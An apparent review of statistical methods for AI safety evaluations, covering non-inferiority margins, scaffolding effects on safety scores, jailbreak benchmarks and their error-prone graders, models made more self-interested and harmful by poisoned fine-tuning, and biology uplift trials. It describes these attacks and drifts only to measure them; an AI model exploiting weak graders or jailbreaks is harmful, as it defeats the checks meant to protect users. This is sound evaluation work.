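The margin sets how much extra harm is tolerated, so a developer should base it on the model's expected use. If a service receives 100,000 requests of the tested kind each month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 2,000 more unsafe answers a month than the baseline would give. That may be tolerable if the unsafe answers are mildly biased sentences, but not if they give real help with a weapon.

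A developer can also set the margin by starting from the number of extra unsafe answers it would accept. If it would accept at most 50 more a month, the margin must be 0.05 percentage points. Even if both models fail only once in 1,000 requests, an unpaired non-inferiority test with that margin and 80% power needs about 49,000 requests per model. Ordinary tests are therefore often too small to show that a new model is no worse on severe harms, and the developer needs other evidence or stronger safeguards.

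*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Gringras notes that the implications of this margin depend on the starting rate. A fall from 70% to 68% safe answers raises the number of unsafe ones by a fifteenth, but a fall from 98% to 96% doubles it. When failures are rare, it is often better to set the margin as a ratio, such as no more than 1.2 times the old failure rate.

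Small permitted declines can also accumulate. If each of five successive models is 2 points less safe than the one before, each is within the margin, but the fifth is 10 points below the original baseline. The STREAM standard warns about this ratcheting problem. A developer can avoid it by comparing every new model with the same fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

### When a test finds few failures or none

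When n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the 3/n upper limit the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded and with its sign reversed. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail, so with no failures its upper end is about 3.7/n.

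Two clean records don't show that two models are equally safe. If the old model fails once in 100,000 requests and the new one fails once in 200, the new model still has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The clean records make an increase of more than about one percentage point unlikely, but they put no limit on the ratio of the two failure rates, which is 500 in this example.

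The rule also assumes independent trials and a grader that catches every failure. If the 300 trials are variants of 20 harmful requests, and the variants of each request nearly always succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 3/20, or 15%. If the grader misses one failure in six, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.6/n. Attackers who search for a weakness don't draw prompts at random, so the failure rate against them may be much higher than the limit.

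When failures are rare, differences between models are hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. If each figure came from 1,000 independent answers, the counts would be 4 and 9, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.27. The difference would be significant only with about 2,000 answers or more from each version. The smaller test wouldn't show that nothing changed, because its results are also compatible with a much larger increase.

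### Checking that the test could have found a problem

A test on which every model gets the same score will show equivalence even if the models behave differently elsewhere. Before relying on a finding of no difference, an evaluator should check that the test can detect a model known to be worse.

Kaplan did this by deliberately making two small open models worse. Kaplan trained them further on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. To check for false positives, Kaplan also compared two samples of answers from the same model and found no difference, as expected. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. When it found no change, Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed.

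The harmful training made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a score averaged over all the questions would not have shown the change.

One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed even after training in which three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An evaluator who tested only the default setting could have found the retrained model equivalent to the original, and an operator who then turned off reasoning to save money would have had a less safe model. A finding of equivalence therefore applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan's evidence comes from one small reasoning model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in others.

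### Is a model as safe inside other software?

Developers usually run safety tests by sending a model one question at a time. Many products instead wrap the model in a scaffold, software that calls it repeatedly or gives it tools. Gringras tested whether safety scores stay the same when this happens. The study compared direct questions with three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools.
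- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize a draft answer before the first copy revises it.
- The map-reduce scaffold splits a task into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the results.

Six models answered 2,617 items from four tests under each condition, and Gringras analyzed 60,112 answers after exclusions. The tests covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest/OR-Bench). Gringras registered the 2-point margin before collecting the data, but later added the sycophancy test and one of the models to the plan.

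Across all four tests, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Both declines are statistically significant (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction), but their 90% intervals, −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3, lie well inside the margin Gringras had set, so they count as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

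Gringras calculated these intervals with a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole items. Clustering narrowed the intervals here because it also paired the answers by item, although it often widens them. When Gringras treated the answers as independent, the 95% intervals for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both included zero.

The two small declines are less certain than they appear from their p-values. Gringras built the study's software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. When that model's answers are excluded, neither decline is statistically significant, but map-reduce still lowers the score by 5.6 points.

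The results for separate tests are much less uniform than the averages. The table gives the change in points from direct questions, with 90% intervals:

| Test | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | +2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | +4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
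| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | +6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Four of the twelve comparisons show equivalence: ReAct on BBQ, sycophancy and TruthfulQA, and the multi-agent scaffold on XSTest/OR-Bench. Another four pass the non-inferiority test but not the equivalence test. The scaffold improved the score in three of these. In the fourth, map-reduce on sycophancy, the interval extends just beyond +2. In the remaining four comparisons, the whole interval lies below −2, so the scaffold made the score worse by more than the margin.

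The multi-agent scaffold's average change of −0.8 therefore combines a large loss on BBQ, the bias test, with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. For someone who uses this scaffold to make decisions about people, the loss on BBQ matters more than the average.

Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over tests. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.2 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Equivalence on average is therefore weak evidence that two conditions are equivalent for any one model.

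Even the large map-reduce decline may come at least partly from how the tests measure safety, so it doesn't show that the models became less safe. BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from the separate parts of the task, and only the final step received the full question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing from multiple-choice to open-ended questions could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points on the same items, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

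### How many items does equivalence take?

Compressed models store their numbers less precisely so that they cost less to run. Companies often release them and say that they perform as well as the originals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. The claims are about ability, not safety, but they need the same equivalence test.

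None of the 16 sources set a margin in advance or published item-level results for the tasks in its claim. Five gave too little information to assess. Singh applied a 2-point margin to the other 11 and judged that 10 of them used enough items. The main fault was therefore missing information rather than small tests. Singh doesn't describe any of the claims as false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the field.

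Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models with public item-level results. About 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points, which is the usual outcome when two models are alike and the test is an ordinary size.

A compressed model can score about the same as the original even when many of its individual answers have changed. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had the same score, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. In a safety test, a compressed model could refuse as many harmful requests as the original but comply with requests that are more dangerous.

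For planning a test, the key quantity is D, the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Singh calculates the number of items as:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / m²

One example compares two compressed versions of the same model on a mathematics test. Their scores differ by only 0.58 points, but D is 17.66%. With a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 2,730 items, which Singh describes as the number needed for an equivalence test with 80% power.

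The arithmetic is right, but the formula gives 80% power for each one-sided test separately. If the true difference is zero, each test fails 20% of the time. With a sample this large, the two can't both fail at once, so the chance of passing both is 60%. For 80% overall power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so 1.282 must replace 0.842. This raises the required sample by 39%, to about 3,780 items.

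The figure of 2,730 is correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test. With the corrected formula, detecting a difference takes fewer items than showing equivalence within a margin of the same size, though Singh says it takes more. At this value of D, detecting a true 2-point difference with 80% power takes about 3,470 items.

The figures for equivalence and non-inferiority assume the true difference is zero. If the model is 1 point worse than its baseline, the test has to distinguish a decline of 1 point from a decline of 2. Even a non-inferiority test then needs about 10,900 items, four times as many.

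The correction affects one of the audited claims, which comes from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method. Its test used 1,838 items. Singh estimated D from other comparisons and calculated that the test needed 2,010 items at the median value of D but 1,364 at the lower quartile, so whether it had enough depended on which value was right. The corrected requirements are about 2,780 and 1,890, and the test falls short of both. The tests behind the other ten claims would still have enough items at the median value of D, because by Singh's calculation each could detect a difference half the size of the margin.

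### What the words in system cards would require

System cards often describe models as "similar" or "not more capable" without stating a margin. In the summary of its June card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behavior in alignment tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview" and ahead of all earlier Claude models. This sentence contains an equivalence claim, a claim that the model is worse and a claim that it is better, and each needs a different test.

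Suppose an evaluator holds 1,000 independent conversations with each of two models and finds misbehavior in 2% of them for both. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +1 percentage point, so the new model could misbehave almost one and a half times as often as the old one. To rule out an increase of half a point with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 9,700 conversations per model, or fewer if pairing helps. Without a stated margin, a reader can't tell whether "roughly comparable" allows the misbehavior rate to rise by a tenth or by half.

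Anthropic also says its models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about prohibited uses, user wellbeing and bias, but reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Separate results like these are more useful than an overall judgment because readers can see where the new model is worse. The company says it has largely fixed the problem in its own app, claude.ai, by changing the instructions it gives the model there. Other companies that build products on the model can't assume they have the same protection.

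On tests of dangerous capabilities, lower scores are more reassuring, so a model is no riskier than its baseline if its score is not much higher. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 is a claim of this type. To support it with test scores, Anthropic would have to show that any lead for Opus 5 is smaller than a stated margin.

The virology test shows how precise such comparisons can be. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 in June. Suppose two older models had scored 0.50 and 0.47, and that each model answered all 322 questions once:

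| Older model's score | Unpaired z | Unpaired p | Paired z, correlation 0.5 | Paired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.47 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 0.001 |

A paired test would find the lead over 0.50 significant if the correlation between the models' marks were above about 0.39, which is plausible for two models from the same developer. A developer that ran only the unpaired test could therefore report no significant increase in a dangerous capability when a paired test on its own item-level data would have found one.

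On the updated version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Under the same assumptions, the paired 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points. The scores would support a claim of equivalence only with a margin of about 9 points, which is too wide to show whether one model is slightly better at virology.

Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a longer virology task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview, but the drop may be due to chance. If the task consisted of right-or-wrong items, a 4-point drop would be significant only with about 800 items in an unpaired test, or 400 in a paired test with a correlation of 0.5. Partial credit usually makes scores less variable and so reduces these numbers, but a task with a few dozen items would still be too small. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as no less capable, which is the cautious choice when deciding on safeguards, because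 it would be risky to treat the model as less dangerous based on a drop that might be chance.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Many safety comparisons use the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get past a model's safeguards that a grader counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They require that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

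The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial. It would be unfair to compare the share of patients alive three years after the standard treatment with the share alive two years after a new one, however many patients took part. Comparisons of attack success rates often have a similar flaw.

One study may give an attacker a single attempt per request, while another counts a request as a success if any of ten attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the success rate is 10% in the first study and about 65% in the second, although the model is equally vulnerable in both. If instead a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 10%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests.

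A model's temperature setting can change how much the chance of success varies between prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues measured success on 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts became much more varied. Two evaluators could therefore get similar results for single attempts but different results for repeated ones merely because they used different temperatures.

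Before comparing two rates, a reader should check that the evaluators used the same harmful requests, number of attempts and definition of success, and gave attackers the same access. The models' settings should also match, unless the comparison is about those settings. A significance test can't correct for these differences.

### Jailbreak 1.0 and its grader

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to avoid many of these problems. Researchers from MLCommons, an industry and academic group that develops standard tests, gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with known methods for getting past safeguards. The models' settings and the automated grader were the same in both conditions.

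The grader judged 11.1% of responses to plain requests unsafe, and 18.7% of responses to requests with an attack applied. Maple and colleagues call this 7.6-point difference the resilience gap. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap is not evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed.

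Comparisons within the new version also need care. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the grader may have misread their answers. The researchers also used one of the smaller models to choose the most effective versions of the attacks and to write the prompts for one attack, so that model's gap may be too large.

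Some categories have more data behind them than others. The largest gap was for violent crimes, where the unsafe rate rose from 1.6% to 16.7%. With 24 requests and eight models, the 1.6% baseline corresponds to 3 of 192 responses. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but 3 responses are too few to say confidently that the attacks made unsafe responses ten times as common.

The larger problem is the grader, which flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones in a set of 859 that people had labeled. If those error rates applied to the main test, the grader would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, even if all of them were safe. It flagged 11.1% and 18.7%, so its error rates there must have been different, and the published rates can't be used to correct the results.

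People labeled only responses to attacked prompts, so the grader's error rate on responses to plain prompts is unknown. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may vary between conditions and that responses to attacked prompts are harder to judge. If the grader falsely flagged 5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 10% of safe responses to attacked prompts, that alone would create a gap of nearly 5 points. Some of the attacks evidently worked, since people labeled some responses unsafe. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and an ordinary confidence interval would not reflect this uncertainty.

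Even a grader with the same error rates for both models distorts an equivalence test. With the published error rates, it would flag 83.6% of unsafe responses and 37.9% of safe ones, so the measured difference between the models would be only 46% of the true difference. A model that was 4 points less safe would appear 1.8 points less safe and, with enough data, would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. A poor grader makes a superiority test harder to pass, but it can make a worse model look acceptable in a non-inferiority or equivalence test.

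MLCommons scores each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system. This is meant to reduce some of the error the two measurements share, but false alarms don't cancel out of a ratio. If the reference gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and another system does so 4% of the time, a grader that falsely flags 10% of safe answers and misses 16.4% of unsafe ones will measure rates of 10.7% and 12.9%, a ratio of 1.2. Under the benchmark's rules, that ratio earns "Good", while the true ratio of 4 would earn "Poor".

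Better human labels would help more than additional attacks. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and agreed well on which were unsafe, but only one person labeled each of the rest. For the next version, the researchers plan a larger set of labels and a new grader. They should also label a random sample of each model's responses to both plain and attacked requests, so they can estimate the grader's errors separately for each group they compare.

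## Retesting published uplift trials

Trials with human participants give the most direct evidence of whether a model makes people more capable. They are also slow and expensive, so most are small. A small trial can find no effect even when the uplift is real, and a high uplift ratio can depend on the results of a handful of people.

### A workflow that almost nobody completed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift published up to that point. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks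 that model the steps of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had access to the models.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gave p = 0.76. The test is suitable because they assigned people individually and each person contributes one result. They had planned a z-test but switched because there were so few successes, and they did so before they learned who was in which group. These results support their statement that they found no significant difference.

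The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. With a control rate of 6.6%, suppose models raised the success rate to 20%. The standard error of the difference would be:

√( 0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 77 ) = 5.4 points

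A one-sided test has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.49 standard errors, which here is 13.4 percentage points. So the trial had an 80% chance of detecting uplift only if models tripled the success rate to about 20%. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, it would have needed about 250 people per group.

The result is still informative despite the trial's low power. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which is good evidence against the 22-point rise in the original plan and the 15-point rise in the forecasts, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. A 5-point rise remains possible, and it could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

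### Near misses on the separate tasks

The most promising result was for cell culture, where participants had to keep cells alive and growing. Of the 77 people with models, 53 succeeded (69%), compared with 42 of the 76 without (55%). The one-sided p-value is 0.059, and a two-sided test would give about 0.1.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 in one group and 40 of 64 in the other succeeded at the task, with a p-value of 0.025 one-sided or 0.05 two-sided. This result looks stronger, but attendance came after random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two groups are no longer comparable if access to a model influenced who kept coming. Any bias is probably small, because the exclusions removed 12 people from one group and 13 from the other, including two from each group who had succeeded.

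The number of tasks is a bigger problem. Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons because they regard each task as a distinct skill. That is defensible for a reader who was interested in cell culture before seeing the results, but not for one who picked it because it had the best result. For the second reader, Holm's method would require a p-value below 0.0125. Neither analysis meets that threshold, so the claim of uplift in cell culture fails, although it would be a sensible target for a follow-up trial. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02), but this mostly measures the same successes in another way.

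Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of 22. The steps aren't independent, because the same people appear at every step and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so this result is not the overwhelming evidence it would otherwise be. Hong and colleagues also ran a better analysis, which used only the furthest step each person reached, and estimated a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped, depending on the task. These correspond roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04.

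The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. Access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access raises the success rate is 85.5%.

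The combined model assumes that effects on different tasks are similar, so it pulls each estimate towards the others. For the three-task sequence, this turns an observed ratio of 0.79 into an estimate of 1.32. Borrowing evidence from other tasks is reasonable when a result depends on only nine successes, but the 1.32 then mostly reflects how people did on the separate tasks, not how many completed all three. The 1.42 is a prediction about new tasks based on a sample of five. The "modest performance benefit" in the paper's abstract is therefore a fair guess, but the trial doesn't establish it.

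### Smaller laboratory pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Participants had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took three days, and could try twice.

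| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Internet only | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Laboratory analysis detected the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |

The p-values are from Fisher's exact test, which Romero-Severson and colleagues didn't run. With five people per group, a difference of fewer than four successes can't be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first row, by Newcombe's method, runs from −16 to 73 percentage points. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with no uplift or a small disadvantage, so they don't show whether the model helped.

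They argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the model and where they go wrong. Such observations are worth collecting. In an early version of the study, for example, they noticed that the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But significance tests account for variation between people, and a decision about safeguards depends on the size of the uplift as well as how it works.

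Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that a pilot the company ran in 2024 found no evidence of uplift among eight people doing basic laboratory tasks, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. When the control group succeeds at nearly everything, a trial can't detect uplift however many people take part. Hong and colleagues' trial had the opposite problem, because few people in either group could finish.

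### Written questions and an odds ratio

The largest reported uplift comes from tasks done on paper and at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from non-STEM backgrounds answer questions from six biology tests, and 47 people with technical backgrounds work on longer programming tasks. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

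The main text describes the interval as one for an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Multiplying odds of 5/95 by 4.16 gives odds equivalent to an accuracy of 18%, which is consistent with 4.16 being an odds ratio. Starting from 5%, the limits of the interval correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%, or about 2.4 to 5.3 times the control group's.

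More seriously, the interval for accuracy may not account for there being only ten people on the written tests. Most of the 206 written questions had two participants each, which makes about 400 answers, or 800 if that means two per condition, so each person contributed dozens. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe models with an effect for each participant, but only for measures such as the length and tone of people's notes. They don't explain there how they calculated the interval for accuracy.

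Elsewhere, the appendix evidently counts some people more than once. It reports, for example, that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. All the percentages in that column fit counts out of 77, but the whole study had only 57 participants. The abstract also overstates the 89.6% result by saying that these people "reported little difficulty", when they only didn't mention any.

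Clustering could make the main result less precise than published. The log odds ratio is 1.43, and the published interval implies a standard error of 0.24. Each person worked both with and without models, so differences in general ability largely cancel out, but differences in how much people benefit remain. Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so that models multiply one person's odds by 1.5 and another's by 11. If the published interval ignores this variation, and if the ten people are treated as the whole study, the standard error rises to 0.40. With the multiplier for ten clusters, the interval for the odds ratio becomes 1.7 to 10.

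That interval is much wider, but it still excludes 1. For it to include 1, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.8, and more than a fifth of people would then do worse with a model than without one. The finding that models helped novices answer these questions therefore still holds, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the published interval indicates.

Another weakness is how Zhang and colleagues assigned people to conditions. The ten participants alternated between working with and without models on successive tasks. Alternation spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly, but unlike random assignment, it lets people know which condition comes next. Participants also chose tasks from a shared list, so someone could in principle have saved easier tasks for one condition. A rule to work on the test with the fewest completed tasks limited that choice.

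People without a model may also have given up sooner, since participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers and could stop when they felt they were making no progress. That would inflate the measured uplift, while carry-over from the tasks done with a model could have made it too small. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap like the one on the Virology Capabilities Test, where people scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without.

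The programming tasks had only about 15 participants each. In the most striking comparison, people with models averaged 0.778 and people without them averaged 0.167. These scores are consistent with 7 of 9 people succeeding with models and 1 of 6 succeeding without them. If those were the counts, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04 before any correction for the number of tests. On a long virology task, people without models scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key research paper.

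### Did assisted novices beat the experts?

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The text gives both the assisted-novice and expert averages for three of these tests. The p-values below assume that two assisted novices answered each question, that all their answers were independent and that the expert averages are exact. All three assumptions make it easier to find a statistically significant difference.

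| Test | Novices with models | Experts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 0.18 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 0.06 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 0.14 |

None of the differences is significant, including the one in the experts' favor. Experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. Experts could use any resources except language models and colleagues, so more time would probably have helped at least some of them. These figures therefore don't support the claim that assisted novices beat experts. A fair test would give both groups the same time limit and ideally include experts using language models, since a well-resourced team would employ them.

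### A protocol trial without standard deviations

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Each biologist had 16 working hours, but some had more days than others in which to use them.

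| Model available | People | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 4 |

Anthropic writes that people with Mythos Preview did better on average than people with Opus 4.6, and significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. The text names no test and gives no standard deviations. A reader can still work out how small the standard deviation would have to be for each gap to be significant. For groups of 12 and 10, a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level has a multiplier of 2.09, so the common standard deviation must be less than:

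gap / ( 2.09 × √(1/12 + 1/10) )

The limit is about 2.6 failures for the gap of 2.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and about 1.5 failures for the gap of 1.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5.

Other details in the card narrow the range of possible standard deviations. The best protocol in the Opus 4.6 group had two critical failures, so with ten people averaging 6.6, the standard deviation is at least 1.6. The best Mythos Preview protocol also had two failures, and at most two people in that group had fewer than four, which puts its standard deviation between about 0.9 and 2.5. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 may be significant, but not if results in the Opus 4.6 group varied widely, and the card doesn't include enough data to tell. Its lead over Opus 4.5 is probably not significant, unless results in that earlier trial varied unusually little.

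The more basic problem with that second comparison is that the two trials had different participants and schedules. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than people with the older Opus 4.5, who had an extra day. Either the newer model was less helpful, or chance and the change in conditions can shift the average by about as much as the 1.3 failures in question. It would be better to compare each model with the control group from its own trial and then test the difference between the two uplifts. But with control groups of 6 and 11, the standard error of that difference is more than 1.5 times that of the direct comparison.

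The claim of an advantage over the internet-only group is better supported and probably holds. People with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 of the available marks, and the control group averaged 0.37. Even with only six controls, a gap this large is significant unless individual scores have a standard deviation above 0.25, which would be a very wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

The retest also supports Anthropic's conclusion that the group with the model fell short of its benchmark. The company had decided to treat the result as notable if that group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The group averaged 4.3. Even with the largest standard deviation that the published details allow, the 95% confidence interval is 2.7 to 5.9, which is entirely above 1.8.

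### Why uplift ratios mislead

Anthropic has summarized some of its trials as ratios. In a 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. People who had a version of the model without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. In another 2025 trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 and eleven without it did the virology protocol task, and the ratio was 1.97.

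An approximate confidence interval for a ratio of two averages uses logarithms. With mA and mB for the averages and sA and sB for their standard errors:

standard error of the log ratio = √( (sA/mA)² + (sB/mB)² )

The limits are the ratio multiplied and divided by e raised to 1.96 times this standard error. Each standard error is divided by its own average, so a small control average makes the ratio very imprecise. The table shows two invented trials, each with ten people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points in both groups:

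| Control average | Average with model | Difference | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.53 | 1.1 to 6.0 |

The same ratio can describe a large, fairly well measured uplift or a modest one barely distinguishable from none. Estimated ratios tend to be too high when the control average is small and uncertain. If chance lowers the control average from 10% to 6%, the second ratio rises to 4.2, but if chance raises the average to 14%, the ratio falls only to 1.8. When few people succeed, one or two more successes can move a ratio from below 1 to above it. If two more people with models had completed the workflow in Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

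Both of Anthropic's ratios probably reflect some real uplift on a written task. The 1.97 ratio would fall short of significance only if the standard deviation of individual scores were larger than the control group's average. For the 2.53 ratio, the standard deviation would have to be over one and a half times that average if each group had ten people. Judging the size of the uplift requires the group averages and their standard errors as well as the ratio.

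The drop from 2.53 to 1.97 doesn't show that the newer model gave less uplift, because the two trials used different tasks. Even if the tasks had been the same, the difference would have had a p-value of about 0.3 if the standard deviation had been half the control average in both trials.

Ratios also depend on how well the control group does. If people without a model score 60%, no model can produce a ratio above 1.67. The scores in the April 2026 trial give a ratio of 1.73 for Mythos Preview, which is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, although the people with Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures. If a developer requires safeguards once the ratio reaches a certain level, that decision will depend on the control group as much as on the model. The difference in points, with its confidence interval, is a better basis for a decision, and the developer can report the ratio beside it.

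### The 2024 studies and the disputed correction

The first widely discussed trials gave much weaker results. RAND, a US research institute, compared plans for biological attacks that small groups wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference. Walsh (2024) points out that this study and a similar one by OpenAI tested access to information rather than the ability to produce anything dangerous.

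RAND's design analyzes results by group, so if its roughly 36 participants worked in threes, it has only 12 independent results. A null result from so few groups can rule out only a very large effect. Anthropic treats its own 2025 trials as an update to RAND's finding because models had improved so much in between. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and grading, and RAND's participants ran into refusals, which Anthropic had removed for its own trials.

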